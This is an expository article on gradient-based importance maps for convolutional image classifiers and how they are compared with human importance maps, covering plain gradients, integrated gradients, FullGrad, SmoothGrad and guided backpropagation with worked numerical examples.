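# Gradient importance maps of convolutional networks and how far they can be compared with human importance maps

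## What importance maps are, for networks and for people

An importance map is an array that gives each pixel or region of an image a number for how much it matters to a decision. The decision is nearly always about a category, such as whether a photograph shows a lighthouse or a windmill, or whether an X-ray looks normal. Researchers compute these maps from trained image classifiers to explain single decisions, and any procedure for doing this is called an attribution method. They also collect importance maps from people, who mark, reveal, draw or look at the parts of a picture that matter for recognising it. The two kinds of map look much the same when laid over the picture as heatmaps. Whether a match between them shows that the network and the person recognise the object in the same way depends on how each map was made.

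### From pixels to class scores

These classifiers are mostly convolutional networks, whose layers apply the same small filters at every position of the image. The image is a grid of numbers, with one brightness value per pixel, or three for colour. A filter is a much smaller grid of weights, often three by three. The network lays the filter over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the value beneath it, adds up the products and moves on to the next patch. The sums, arranged by position, form a feature map, which is high wherever the patch resembles the pattern in the filter. Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, counts nine weights for a three-by-three filter on a grey image and 27 on a colour image, however large the image is. If the picture shifts by two pixels, the high values in the feature map also shift by two pixels.

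A simple function called ReLU follows the filters and replaces every negative number with zero: ReLU(u) = max(0, u). Without it, stacking layers would add nothing, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum. Pooling then shrinks the feature maps. The most common form keeps only the largest value in each two-by-two window, which halves the height and width. Five halvings reduce a 224-by-224-pixel image to a seven-by-seven grid, so importance maps that start from a late layer are coarse. Filters, ReLU and pooling alternate through the network. Early layers respond to colours and textures, and later layers respond to shapes and objects.

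The last layer forms one weighted sum per class from whatever features remain. This number is the class score, also called a logit; *Deep Learning Activation Functions* (2024) defines it as the numerical output of the final linear layer. Class scores are not probabilities. As *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) points out, nothing stops them from being negative or from adding up to something other than 1. The softmax function repairs both:

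$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of class $i$ and $p_i$ its probability. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three classes become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The order of the classes stays the same, but each probability depends on all the scores. If the second score drops from 1 to −1, the probability of the first class rises to 0.84 although its own score is unchanged. This is a reason to use the score rather than the probability to find what in the image supports "dog", as opposed to what counts against "wolf".

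### Gradients, and the map that people make

A derivative measures the effect of a small change. Suppose one pixel gets brighter by 0.01 and the score for "dog" rises from 4.200 to 4.203. The derivative of the score with respect to that pixel is then about 0.003 / 0.01, or 0.3. A negative derivative would mean that brightening the pixel lowers the score, and a derivative of zero would mean that a small change has almost no effect.

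The gradient is the full set of these derivatives, one per pixel, or three per pixel in a colour image. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of them, and software computes them all in one backward pass through the network instead of changing the pixels one at a time. Changing values one at a time is still a useful check on the calculation. Birchfield does this for the weights of a very small model, and the two results differ by about a billionth. The derivatives of a class score, arranged in the shape of the image, form a gradient map.

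Training a network also uses gradients, but those are derivatives of the network's error with respect to its weights, and training uses them to adjust the weights. A gradient map keeps the weights fixed and uses derivatives of the score with respect to the pixels. The map holds only for small changes around one particular image, so it may not predict what happens to the score when someone covers the dog's head with a grey square.

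A human importance map shares only its pixel grid with a gradient map, because it records people's choices rather than rates of change. In *What are the visual features underlying human versus machine vision?* (Linsley, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2017), pairs of people played an online game in which one player uncovered parts of an image until the other could name the object. The resulting map records how often, on average, players uncovered each pixel. For a picture of glasses, it showed the frame as more important than the lenses.

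Dark areas also mean different things in network maps and eye-movement maps. Müller, Dürschmidt and colleagues (2023), in *Do humans and Convolutional Neural Networks attend to similar areas*, note that a standard convolutional network processes the whole image, with nothing like selective attention. A dark area in its map is one that did not contribute to the decision, while a dark area in an eye-movement map may be one that nobody looked at.

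### Measuring agreement by rank correlation

To compare two maps, researchers bring them to the same size and treat each as a long list with one entry per pixel. The ordinary measure of agreement between two such lists is Pearson's correlation. *Comparing Human Gaze and Vision-Language Model Attention in Safety-Relevant Environments* (2026) applies it to heatmaps from the AI model GPT-4o and the averaged gaze of people on 33 images:

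$$r = \frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i x_i^2 \, \sum_i y_i^2}}$$

Here $x_i$ is the first map's value at pixel $i$ minus that map's mean, and $y_i$ is the same for the second map. The numerator grows when both maps are above their means at the same pixels, and the denominator keeps the result between −1 and 1.

Rank correlation, or Spearman's ρ, is the same formula applied to ranks. Each value gives way to its position in the ordering of its own map, from 1 for the least important pixel to $n$ for the most important, and pixels that tie share the average of their positions. Where there are no ties the formula shortens to

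$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of pixel $i$. An invented example with five pixels:

| Pixel | Network value | Human count | Network rank | Human rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.9 | 12 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| b | 0.4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| c | 0.3 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| d | 0.1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| e | 0.0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Pearson's formula gives 0.95 on the raw values because the shared peak at pixel a dominates the sums. Linsley and colleagues chose ranks because their maps were sparse and none of them passed a test for a normal distribution. Ranks also make units irrelevant, since any rescaling that preserves the order of the pixels leaves ρ unchanged.

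The drawback is that ρ also depends on the order of the unimportant pixels. Suppose a dog fills a tenth of the picture and the human map is zero everywhere else. If the network map ranks every dog pixel above every background pixel but has small, meaningless values scattered over the background, ρ is only about 0.52, even though the two maps agree completely on where the dog is.

People do not agree perfectly with each other either. When Linsley and colleagues split their players at random into two groups and correlated the groups' average maps, they found a ρ of 0.88 in one experiment and 0.79 in another. It is fairer to compare a network's score with those figures than with 1.

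### Importance and bottom-up saliency

Researchers use the term "saliency map" for both of these objects and for something else. Those who study neural networks often use it for the gradient map, as Birchfield does. Those who study human vision use it for records or predictions of where people look. They also speak of bottom-up saliency, which is how strongly an image region stands out by contrast, colour or edges, whatever the task. An algorithm can compute bottom-up saliency from the picture alone, without a classifier or an observer. A red buoy in a photograph of a harbour stands out whatever the question, but its importance depends on whether the question is "harbour or lake?" or "morning or evening?".

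Linsley and colleagues checked whether the choices in their game simply followed what stands out in an image. They found a rank correlation of 0.00 between the human importance maps and a bottom-up saliency algorithm tuned to give maps of similar sparsity. With DeepGaze II, a model that predicts eye fixations, the correlation was 0.03. A further round of the game used pictures from SALICON, a dataset of where people look, estimated from their mouse movements during free viewing. The correlation there was small but detectable, at 0.14.

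This is good evidence that importance and saliency can differ, at least when a player deliberately selects what another person needs to see. It applies less easily to maps made from eye movements. Müller and colleagues note that people tend to look at faces, and at the middle of a picture even when the relevant content is at the edge, for reasons that have little to do with the task. They add that salient and meaningful regions overlap so much in real scenes that researchers still dispute whether saliency has an independent influence. Networks may also respond to edges and strong colours in general, as Zhang and colleagues (2019) reported in work that Müller and colleagues review. A gaze map and a network map could then agree merely because both follow the contours of the picture, and a comparison that does not measure bottom-up saliency cannot rule this out.

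### Why researchers compare the maps

Much of the interest in importance maps comes from classifiers that give the right answer for the wrong reason. Müller and colleagues describe a network that used snow to classify a dog as a husky, and others that missed cows on a beach or reported sheep on empty green hills. Accuracy on ordinary test images does not reveal this reliance on the background, because objects in those images usually appear against the backgrounds the network expects.

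Birchfield deliberately built such a case by training a network to distinguish cats from cars after adding a small white square to the top-left corner of every car picture in the training set. The network reached 98.0% accuracy on test images with the square and 63.0% on images without it. In 96.0% of the images with the square, the peak of the gradient map fell inside it. This is a classroom demonstration on tiny pictures, from lecture notes that an AI model largely wrote under his direction, and he knew where to look. With ordinary photographs, nobody knows beforehand, but a human map can substitute for that knowledge. People will mark the car, so a network map that peaks in the corner of the picture is worth checking, though the network may also have found real evidence that people overlook.

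Vision scientists also compare the maps to test convolutional networks as models of human vision. The networks are candidates because they rival people in accuracy on some recognition tasks, and because those that recognise objects better have also tended to fit recordings from the primate visual cortex better. But equal accuracy doesn't show that networks and people use the same parts of the image. A network that classifies images in a different way from people may still be very useful, but it is a poor model of human vision. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) scores its networks' maps against ClickMe, a large collection of human importance maps, as one test of how closely the networks resemble people.

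In medicine, researchers often use an expert as the standard for judging a network's map. Singh and colleagues (2020), as summarised by Müller and colleagues, found that maps from a classifier of skin diseases highlighted fingers, lips or hair instead of the diseased skin. For chest X-rays, Lanfredi and colleagues (2021) found that network and human maps agreed more on abnormal images than on normal ones, presumably because an abnormality gives both the network and the person something definite to respond to. Müller and colleagues also cite evidence that people lose confidence in a network whose map makes no sense to them, even when the network performs no worse. Agreement with human maps may therefore make people more willing to accept a classifier without improving its diagnoses.

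### Three possible causes of a difference

In all these uses, it is hard to tell whether a difference between the two maps comes from the network, the method that made its map, or the way researchers collected the human map.

Each of the three has an effect. Müller and colleagues report from earlier work that deeper networks give maps closer to human ones, which suggests that the choice of network matters. To compare methods, Linsley and colleagues made maps from a single network, VGG16, in several ways. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the class score back through the layers and divides it among the pixels, gave a correlation of 0.33 with the human maps. A sensitivity analysis, which estimates how strongly a change at each pixel affects the decision, gave 0.03. A researcher who had run only the sensitivity analysis would have concluded that VGG16 and people have almost nothing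 in common.

Müller and colleagues kept the network and the method fixed and varied what people did. Their 25 participants categorised 60 pictures under three conditions: looking freely, deliberately looking at the relevant areas, and outlining those areas. On pictures of single objects, the outlines came closest to the network's maps. On indoor scenes, free gaze was the least similar, and on landscapes similarity was low in all three conditions. Because the network's maps stayed the same, these differences came from the human maps. A single correlation between a network map and a human map reflects the network, the method and the human task together, and only experiments that vary one while holding the others fixed can separate their effects.

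## How a plain gradient map is computed

Most work on gradient maps starts from the method in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013). The method turns the derivatives of a class score into a map by taking their absolute values and keeping the largest of the three colour values at each pixel. Baehrens and colleagues had applied a similar technique to Bayesian classifiers in 2010.

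### The first-order approximation

The argument begins with a very simple classifier, whose score for class $c$ is a weighted sum of the pixel values $I$ plus a constant:

$$S_c(I) = w_c^\top I + b_c$$

Here the weights show directly how much each pixel matters, whatever the picture. A convolutional network has no such fixed list of weights, because ReLU and pooling make its score a highly non-linear function of the image. But near one particular image $I_0$, a linear function can approximate the score:

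$$S_c(I) \approx w^\top I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

This is the first-order Taylor expansion. The weights are now the derivatives at $I_0$, so every image has its own.

Simonyan and colleagues expected the pixels with large derivatives to lie on the object, but this is a guess about trained networks that the expansion does not guarantee.

A colour image has three derivatives per pixel, and the map needs one number. The recipe takes the largest absolute value:

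$$M_{ij} = \max_k |w_{ijk}|$$

where $i$ and $j$ give the pixel's row and column and $k$ runs over red, green and blue. Derivatives of 0.1, −0.4 and 0.2 give a map value of 0.4.

### The backward pass, layer by layer

A network is a chain of layers, so the chain rule gives the derivative of the score as a product with one factor per layer. *Part Detector Discovery in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2014) writes each factor as a Jacobian matrix, which lists the derivative of every output of a layer with respect to every input. In practice, software computes the product without writing out these matrices. It starts at the class score and works backwards, converting the derivatives with respect to each layer's outputs into derivatives with respect to its inputs.

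In the last layer, which computes a weighted sum, this means multiplying by the weights. Max pooling sends the signal only to the position that held the largest value in its window. The other positions get zero because a small change to them would not change the maximum.

In the backward pass, ReLU lets the signal through only where its input was positive. The derivative does not exist at exactly zero, so software sets it to zero there (Jiang and Zavala, 2021, *Convolutional Neural Nets in Chemical Engineering*). The deconvolutional network, a visualisation method from Zeiler and Fergus (2013, *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*), differs from the gradient only at ReLU layers, where it blocks the signal if the signal itself is negative, regardless of the input.

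A convolution spreads the signal back through its filter. If the filter has weights $f_0, f_1, \dots$ and its output at position $k$ is $u_k = \sum_m f_m x_{k+m}$, then

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_j} = \sum_m f_m \frac{\partial S}{\partial u_{j-m}}$$

Each pixel collects a share from every filter position that covered it, multiplied by the weight that lay over it there.

### A worked example

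A small example network takes a one-dimensional image of four pixels, (1, 3, 2, 0), and applies a single filter, (−1, 1), which subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour. It then applies ReLU, max-pools over all positions, and multiplies the result by an output weight of 3.

| Layer | Forward pass | Backward signal at the layer's input |
|---|---|---|
| Filter (−1, 1) | (1, 3, 2, 0) → (2, −1, −2) | (−3, 3, 0, 0) |
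| ReLU | (2, −1, −2) → (2, 0, 0) | (3, 0, 0) |
| Max pool | (2, 0, 0) → 2 | (3, 0, 0) |
| Output weight 3 | 2 → 6 | 3 |

The forward pass goes down the table and gives a score of 6. The backward pass goes up the table, starting with a value of 1. The output weight multiplies this by 3, and the pool passes the result to the first position, which held the maximum. ReLU was active there, so it leaves the 3 unchanged. The filter multiplies it by −1 for the first pixel and by 1 for the second, so the gradient is (−3, 3, 0, 0).

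The gradient can depend on whether the filter is flipped. Jiang and Zavala point out that PyTorch and similar libraries slide the filter over the image unflipped, whereas mathematical convolution flips it first. With a flipped filter, the score would still be 6, but the gradient would be (0, 0, 3, −3).

Now raise the third pixel and leave the rest alone.

| Third pixel | Filter outputs | Score | Gradient |
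|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2, −1, −2 | 6 | (−3, 3, 0, 0) |
| 4 | 2, 1, −4 | 6 | (−3, 3, 0, 0) |
| 4.9 | 2, 1.9, −4.9 | 6 | (−3, 3, 0, 0) |
| 5.1 | 2, 2.1, −5.1 | 6.3 | (0, −3, 3, 0) |
| 6 | 2, 3, −6 | 9 | (0, −3, 3, 0) |

When the third pixel rises above 5, the second filter output exceeds the first, and the max pool selects it instead. The score stays at 6 until the third pixel reaches 5 and rises steadily from there, but the gradient changes abruptly from (−3, 3, 0, 0) to (0, −3, 3, 0). The third pixel's importance goes from zero to tied for highest, and the derivative for the second pixel changes sign. A real network has many pooling windows, and such switches are one source of the speckle in its gradient maps.

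### Sensitivity, contribution and absence

A gradient map shows only how sensitive one score is to small changes around one image. In the example, the third pixel has a derivative of zero at the original image, but raising it from 2 to 6 lifts the score from 6 to 9.

The map is also an unreliable guide to what happens when part of the image is missing. Setting the second pixel to 0 changes the input to (1, 0, 2, 0). The linear approximation predicts that the score will fall by 9, from 6 to −3. But the filter outputs become −1, 2 and −2, the pool outputs the second of them, and the score stays at 6. Removing one of the two most sensitive pixels has no effect on the score because another edge in the image takes over. For the first pixel, the approximation happens to be exact: setting it to 0 should add 3, and the score does rise to 9. The gradient alone doesn't distinguish the two cases. Zeiler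 and Fergus tested the effect of absence directly by covering parts of the image and recording how the classifier's output changed.

Sensitivity also differs from contribution, the share of the score that a pixel accounts for. In the linear classifier, a black pixel with value 0 and weight 3 adds nothing to the score, though its derivative is as large as that of a bright pixel with the same weight. Something similar happened with real photographs in the network that Birchfield trained to rely on a white square in the corner. When he showed it images without the square, the gradient map still peaked in that corner in 56.0% of them. The missing square contributed nothing, but the score was still very sensitive to changes in that corner. Conversely, a pixel may contribute decisively to the score and still have a derivative near zero because the score has levelled off.

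### Choices that change the map

Two researchers can get different gradient maps from the same network and image. The first decision is which output to differentiate. Simonyan and colleagues used the class score to keep other classes from influencing the result, a reason they gave for a related technique that generates an image that maximizes a class score. When they maximized the class probability instead, the results were less striking.

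Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, work out how the two derivatives are related. For a pixel value $x$, scores $z$ and probabilities $p$, their formula can be rearranged as

$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial x} = p_c \sum_{k \neq c} p_k \left( \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x} - \frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x} \right)$$

The probability map therefore contrasts the class with the other classes, giving more weight to the more probable ones. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves the same relation for Grad-CAM, which computes coarser maps from a late layer. Suppose "dog", "wolf" and "cat" have probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the maps are for "dog". If brightening one pixel raises all three scores at a rate of 0.3, its value is 0.3 in the score map and 0 in the probability map. If a second pixel has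 derivatives of 0.1 for "dog", −0.1 for "wolf" and 0 for "cat", its values are 0.1 and about 0.04, so the two maps rank the pixels in opposite order.

Readers cannot always tell from a method's name which output its user chose. Lerma and Lucas found software for Grad-CAM that uses probabilities, although the original method uses scores. Jiang and Zavala differentiate the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. For a classifier with the usual cross-entropy loss, the derivative of the loss is the derivative of the correct class's probability $p_c$, divided by −$p_c$. The absolute values of the two derivatives therefore rank the pixels identically.

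The next decision is whether to keep the signs of the derivatives. A negative derivative only means that the class score would rise if the pixel value fell, but it is easy to misread as evidence against the class. *A matter of attitude* (2023) explains this and proposes separate maps for positive and negative derivatives, because taking absolute values mixes them. In an example from *SmoothGrad* (2017), a white ball on a dark background would have positive derivatives and a dark ball on a bright background negative ones. The sign is therefore informative for handwritten digits that are always white, but absolute values gave clearer pictures for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

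The choice between signed and absolute gradients can decide the outcome of a comparison with human maps. Suppose someone marks the first two pixels of the worked example as equally important and the others as irrelevant. Their map has a rank correlation of 1 with the absolute gradient, (3, 3, 0, 0), but 0 with the signed gradient, (−3, 3, 0, 0), because the signed gradient ranks the first pixel below the two that have no effect.

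Taking absolute values can make a map misleading when a method sums several feature maps. *Rethinking Positive Aggregation and Propagation of Gradients in Gradient-based Saliency Methods* (2020) reports that taking absolute values in Grad-CAM before the summation produced silhouettes of prominent objects that had little to do with the predicted class. Such a map could agree well with human maps while revealing nothing about the network's decision.

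Colour images also need a rule for combining channels. Besides the maximum absolute value, *There and Back Again* (2020) considers the sum and the norm, which is the square root of the summed squares. Compare a pixel with derivatives (0.3, −0.3, 0) and another with (0.2, 0.2, 0.2):

| Rule | (0.3, −0.3, 0) | (0.2, 0.2, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum absolute value | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Sum | 0 | 0.60 |
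| Norm | 0.42 | 0.35 |

The sum of the gradient over the three color channels measures how the network's output responds to brightening all three equally, so it misses a pixel where only a shift between red and green matters.

Blurring replaces each value with a weighted average of its neighbourhood, which smooths the speckle and makes the map's texture more like that of human maps. The result depends on whether the blur comes before or after the absolute value. Blurring the absolute gradient of the worked example with weights of ¼, ½ and ¼, treating everything beyond the edges as zero, gives (2.25, 2.25, 0.75, 0). Blurring the signed gradient first and then taking absolute values gives (0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0), because neighbouring values of opposite sign partly cancel. In both cases the third pixel, which had no effect on the score, now has some importance.

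None of these options is best for every purpose. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) found that its default post-processing did well on tests that alter pixels but badly on a task where signs matter, and it advises choosing the post-processing to suit the evaluation. That is sensible for someone building a tool, but in a comparison with human maps it lets researchers adjust the blur or the channel rule until agreement looks good, so they need to fix these choices beforehand. *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) treats both the output and the post-processing as confounding factors when comparing attribution methods, and looks for one setup that suits them all.

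### Early uses for finding objects

Simonyan and colleagues computed their maps with a network of five convolutional and three fully connected layers, trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs in 1000 classes. They made ten sub-images of each test image by cropping and mirroring it, computed a map for each, and averaged the maps. The published maps are these averages, so they are not strictly plain gradient maps.

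They then used the maps to locate objects in the 2013 ImageNet contest, which asked for a box around the object. Since a map might cover only the most distinctive part of an object, such as a dog's face, they used colour to find the rest. They modelled the object's colours from the top 5% of pixels in the map and the background's colours from the bottom 30%. A segmentation algorithm called GraphCut used these models to separate the object from the background, and they drew the box around the largest connected piece of foreground. They repeated this for each of the network's top five predicted classes.

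The error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which was trained on images with boxes drawn around the objects. Their entry the year before, also trained on boxes, had an error rate of 50.0%. The 46.4% was a strong result for a network trained only on class labels, and it supports the guess that sensitive pixels tend to lie on the object. But the colour segmentation also helped place the boxes, and a well-placed box does not show which pixels drove the decision.

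In 2015, *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* introduced class activation mapping, which also locates objects without training on bounding boxes but reads their position from the last feature maps. *SonoNet* (2016) combined gradients with feature maps to find fetal anatomy in ultrasound images. Because a pixel can have a strong gradient even where the class score is not high, the method first selected the high-scoring areas and gave them more influence on the gradient map.

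## Methods that average, integrate or coarsen the gradient

A plain gradient map is speckled, and it measures sensitivity rather than contribution. Most later methods address one of these problems. They all start from the same kind of derivative, but their values measure different things.

### From sensitivity to contribution

The cheapest change is to multiply each derivative by the value of its pixel, a method called gradient times input:

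$$x_i \, \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}$$

In a linear classifier, this product is exactly what the pixel adds to the score. In the earlier example, the pixels were (1, 3, 2, 0) and the gradient was (−3, 3, 0, 0). The products are (−3, 9, 0, 0), and they add up to the network's score of 6. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* proves that the products add up to the score in every ReLU network without bias terms, the constants a layer adds to its weighted sums. In such a network, doubling all the pixels doubles the score.

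Multiplying the gradient by the input takes almost no extra computation, but it can distort the map. If black has the value 0, the map will never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the network recognises the ball correctly. *SmoothGrad* gives this example and adds that the product can copy edges from the photograph into places where the gradient has none. The map then looks sharper and more like the object, but the extra sharpness comes from the photograph rather than the network.

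Nor does the multiplication help where the output has levelled off, which is known as saturation. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with a function of one input:

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays at 1 for larger x. At x = 2 the derivative is 0, so gradient times input is also 0, even though raising the input from 0 to 2 increased the output from 0 to 1.

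Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight path from a baseline image $x'$ to the actual image $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The baseline represents the absence of signal and is usually a black image for photographs. $F$ is the network's output for the class, either the score or the probability. In the saturation example with a baseline of 0, the derivative is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives 1.

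The values always add up to the difference between the outputs at the image and at the baseline, a property called completeness. Software replaces the integral with a sum over equally spaced points, each of which requires its own gradient. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough to bring the sum within 5% of the integral, and advise checking the total against the difference in output. For the saturation example, their formula gives 0.8 with five points and 0.99 with 300.

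They also applied the method to a network that grades diabetic eye disease. The values were positive around the edges of lesions and negative inside them, and they took this to mean that the network focuses on the boundary. Taking absolute values would have filled in the lesions, which might have made the map look more like a doctor's outline but would have hidden that the interiors counted against the grade.

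Sundararajan and colleagues argued for integrated gradients from axioms because they could not find an experiment that separates a faulty method from a faulty network. One candidate was to measure how much of the map falls inside a box that a person has drawn around the object, but the surroundings can be real evidence too. For a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, for example, integrated gradients also marked the leaf. One of their axioms, which the plain gradient violates, requires an input to get a non-zero value if the image and the baseline differ only in that input and produce different outputs. Another, which layer-wise relevance propagation violates, requires two networks with identical outputs for all inputs to get identical maps.

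These axioms do not determine the path. The straight line is the only single path that always gives equal credit to two inputs that play the same role and have the same values. Averaging over several paths is also possible and can give a different result. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients credit the whole output of 1 to x₁. Switching the inputs on one at a time and averaging over both orders gives each of them 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result to the other is somewhat subjective.

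### How the baseline changes the map

For the saturation example at x = 2, the attribution is 1 with a baseline of 0, 0.5 with a baseline of 0.5, and 0 with any baseline of 1 or more.

With photographs, the factor $x_i - x'_i$ makes the map zero wherever the image matches the baseline. A black baseline therefore sets the black ball to zero, just as gradient times input does. A white baseline lets the ball appear but sets the white background to zero. If a person marked the ball as important, their marks would agree much better with the second map, although both maps come from the same network.

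Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with an output near zero and no content. A black image and random noise both qualify, though the black image may show edges more cleanly. An output near zero is not enough by itself. A tiny, carefully designed change can give a photograph of a microscope an "elephant" score of zero, but using that photograph as the baseline would leave traces of the microscope in the map.

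Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list further options for the baseline, including the average of the data, a blurred copy of the image, and an average over many baselines drawn from the training set. Averaging over ten baselines takes ten times as long as using one. Other variants keep the baseline but change the path, for example by running it through progressively sharper copies of the image. Sarpong and Commey argue that an attribution is meaningful only relative to such choices, so researchers should report them. They also cite Krishna and colleagues, who compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

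### FullGrad and the bias terms

Integrated gradients can also rank inputs in a way that contradicts their effect on the output at the current input values. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* gives an example with two inputs, where the output is x₁ + 3x₂ when both inputs are at most 1 and 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1.

| Input | Gradient at the input | Integrated gradients from (0, 0) |
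|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | (3, 1) | (2.5, 3.5) |
| (2, 2) | (3, 1) | (4, 4) |
| (4, 4) | (3, 1) | (10, 6) |

In every row, the output is three times as sensitive to x₁ as to x₂. The ranking changes only because a different share of the path lies in the region where x₂ matters more.

The paper proves that no map with one number per pixel can avoid this kind of conflict in general. Near any given image, a ReLU network is a linear function with one weight per pixel plus a constant. A map that accounts for the whole output has to include the constant, and one number per pixel leaves no room for it. The paper's solution is to count the contributions of the bias terms $b_j$ separately:

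$$f(x) = \sum_i x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} + \sum_j b_j \frac{\partial f}{\partial b_j}$$

The saturation example, a − ReLU(b − x) with a = b = 1, has two biases. At x = 2, a contributes 1, while the input and b contribute 0. This accounts for the whole output without a baseline, but the credit now goes to a constant in the network. Integrated gradients credit the input because they compare it with zero. Both attributions are correct, since the first divides up the output at x = 2 and the second divides up the change in output between x = 0 and x = 2.

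A convolutional layer adds the same bias at every position, so the contributions of that bias form a map of their own. FullGrad combines these maps into one picture:

$$\psi\left(x \odot \nabla_x f\right) + \sum_{l}\sum_{c} \psi\left(f^{b}_{l,c}\right)$$

Here $x \odot \nabla_x f$ is gradient times input, and $f^{b}_{l,c}$ is the map of bias contributions for filter $c$ in layer $l$. The function ψ takes absolute values, rescales them to between 0 and 1, and enlarges the map to the size of the image. After these steps the values no longer add up to the output. The final map also leaves out the biases of fully connected layers, because they have no position in the image. FullGrad needs only one backward pass, but the software must store the gradients from every layer. Its maps tend to fill the inside of an object, whereas plain gradients, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad mostly mark the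 outline.

### Averaging over noisy copies

SmoothGrad deals with the speckle. The researchers who proposed it moved a photograph a short distance towards a noisy copy and recorded the derivatives for one pixel along the way. To a person the photograph looked the same throughout, and the network kept classifying it correctly, but the derivatives fluctuated sharply. They concluded that the gradient at a single point means less than an average over the neighbourhood:

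$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} M_c(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

SmoothGrad averages the gradient map $M_c$ over copies of a picture, each with fresh random noise $\varepsilon_k$ added to every pixel. *SmoothGrad* recommends noise with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and reports little visible improvement beyond 50 copies. Averaging over 50 copies takes 50 times as much computation as a plain gradient map. Researchers can average integrated gradients in the same way, but 50 copies with 20 points on each path require 1,000 gradients for one picture.

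In the earlier worked example, the gradient jumped from (−3, 3, 0, 0) to (0, −3, 3, 0) as the third pixel passed 5. Averaging removes this jump. If the pixel is at 4.9, moderate noise pushes almost half of the copies over the threshold, so the average is close to (−1.5, 0, 1.5, 0), and it is nearly the same at 5.1. But the second pixel's value is now near zero, even though its derivative is large in every copy, because the positive and negative derivatives cancel. Taking absolute values before averaging would give about (1.5, 3, 1.5, 0) instead.

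The average of the derivatives is the derivative of the average, so SmoothGrad with many copies approaches the gradient of the mean score over noisy versions of the image. In effect, it filters out the fastest variations of the score. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the resulting local explanation as slightly less precise. There is some dispute about what the averaging achieves. According to the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), Seo and colleagues concluded that it does not smooth the gradient of the prediction function. SmoothGrad also does little to reduce the problem of saturation. In the example at x = 2, noise with a standard deviation of 0.4 brings fewer than one copy in a hundred below 1, where the derivative is not zero.

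SmoothGrad's developers had no quantitative test for choosing the noise level, so they chose it by eye, judging partly by whether the highlights stayed on the object. SmoothGrad may therefore agree better with human maps partly because people chose settings that looked right to them. The developers also found that adding noise during training made the maps cleaner, and that combining this with SmoothGrad worked best. Training with noise changes the network itself, so a cleaner map may then reflect a real difference in how the network classifies.

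*Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) describes two later variants. NoiseGrad adds the noise to the network's weights, and FusionGrad adds it to both the weights and the image.

### Guided backpropagation

Guided backpropagation changes the backward pass itself. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, wanted to see what activates the higher layers of a network without max pooling. The deconvolutional network did not give them recognisable pictures there, so they combined its rule with that of the ordinary gradient. If $u$ is the input to a ReLU and $g$ is the signal arriving from the layer above, the signal passed down is

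$$g \ \text{ if } u > 0 \text{ and } g > 0, \qquad \text{otherwise } 0$$

Guided backpropagation passes a signal back through a ReLU only if the unit's input was positive in the forward pass and the signal arriving from the layer above is also positive. The plain gradient requires only the first condition and the deconvolutional network only the second. The second condition is meant to block signals from units that lower the activation under study. Springenberg and colleagues point out that the result is not a true gradient.

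Guided backpropagation can give a pixel the opposite sign from its derivative. Suppose a pixel feeds two active units, one that adds three times its value to the score and one that subtracts five times its value. The derivative is 3 − 5 = −2, so brightening the pixel lowers the score. Guided backpropagation drops the −5 and gives 3. In the saturation example it gives 0 everywhere, even at x = 0.5 where the derivative is 1, because the gradient passed back to the ReLU is negative.

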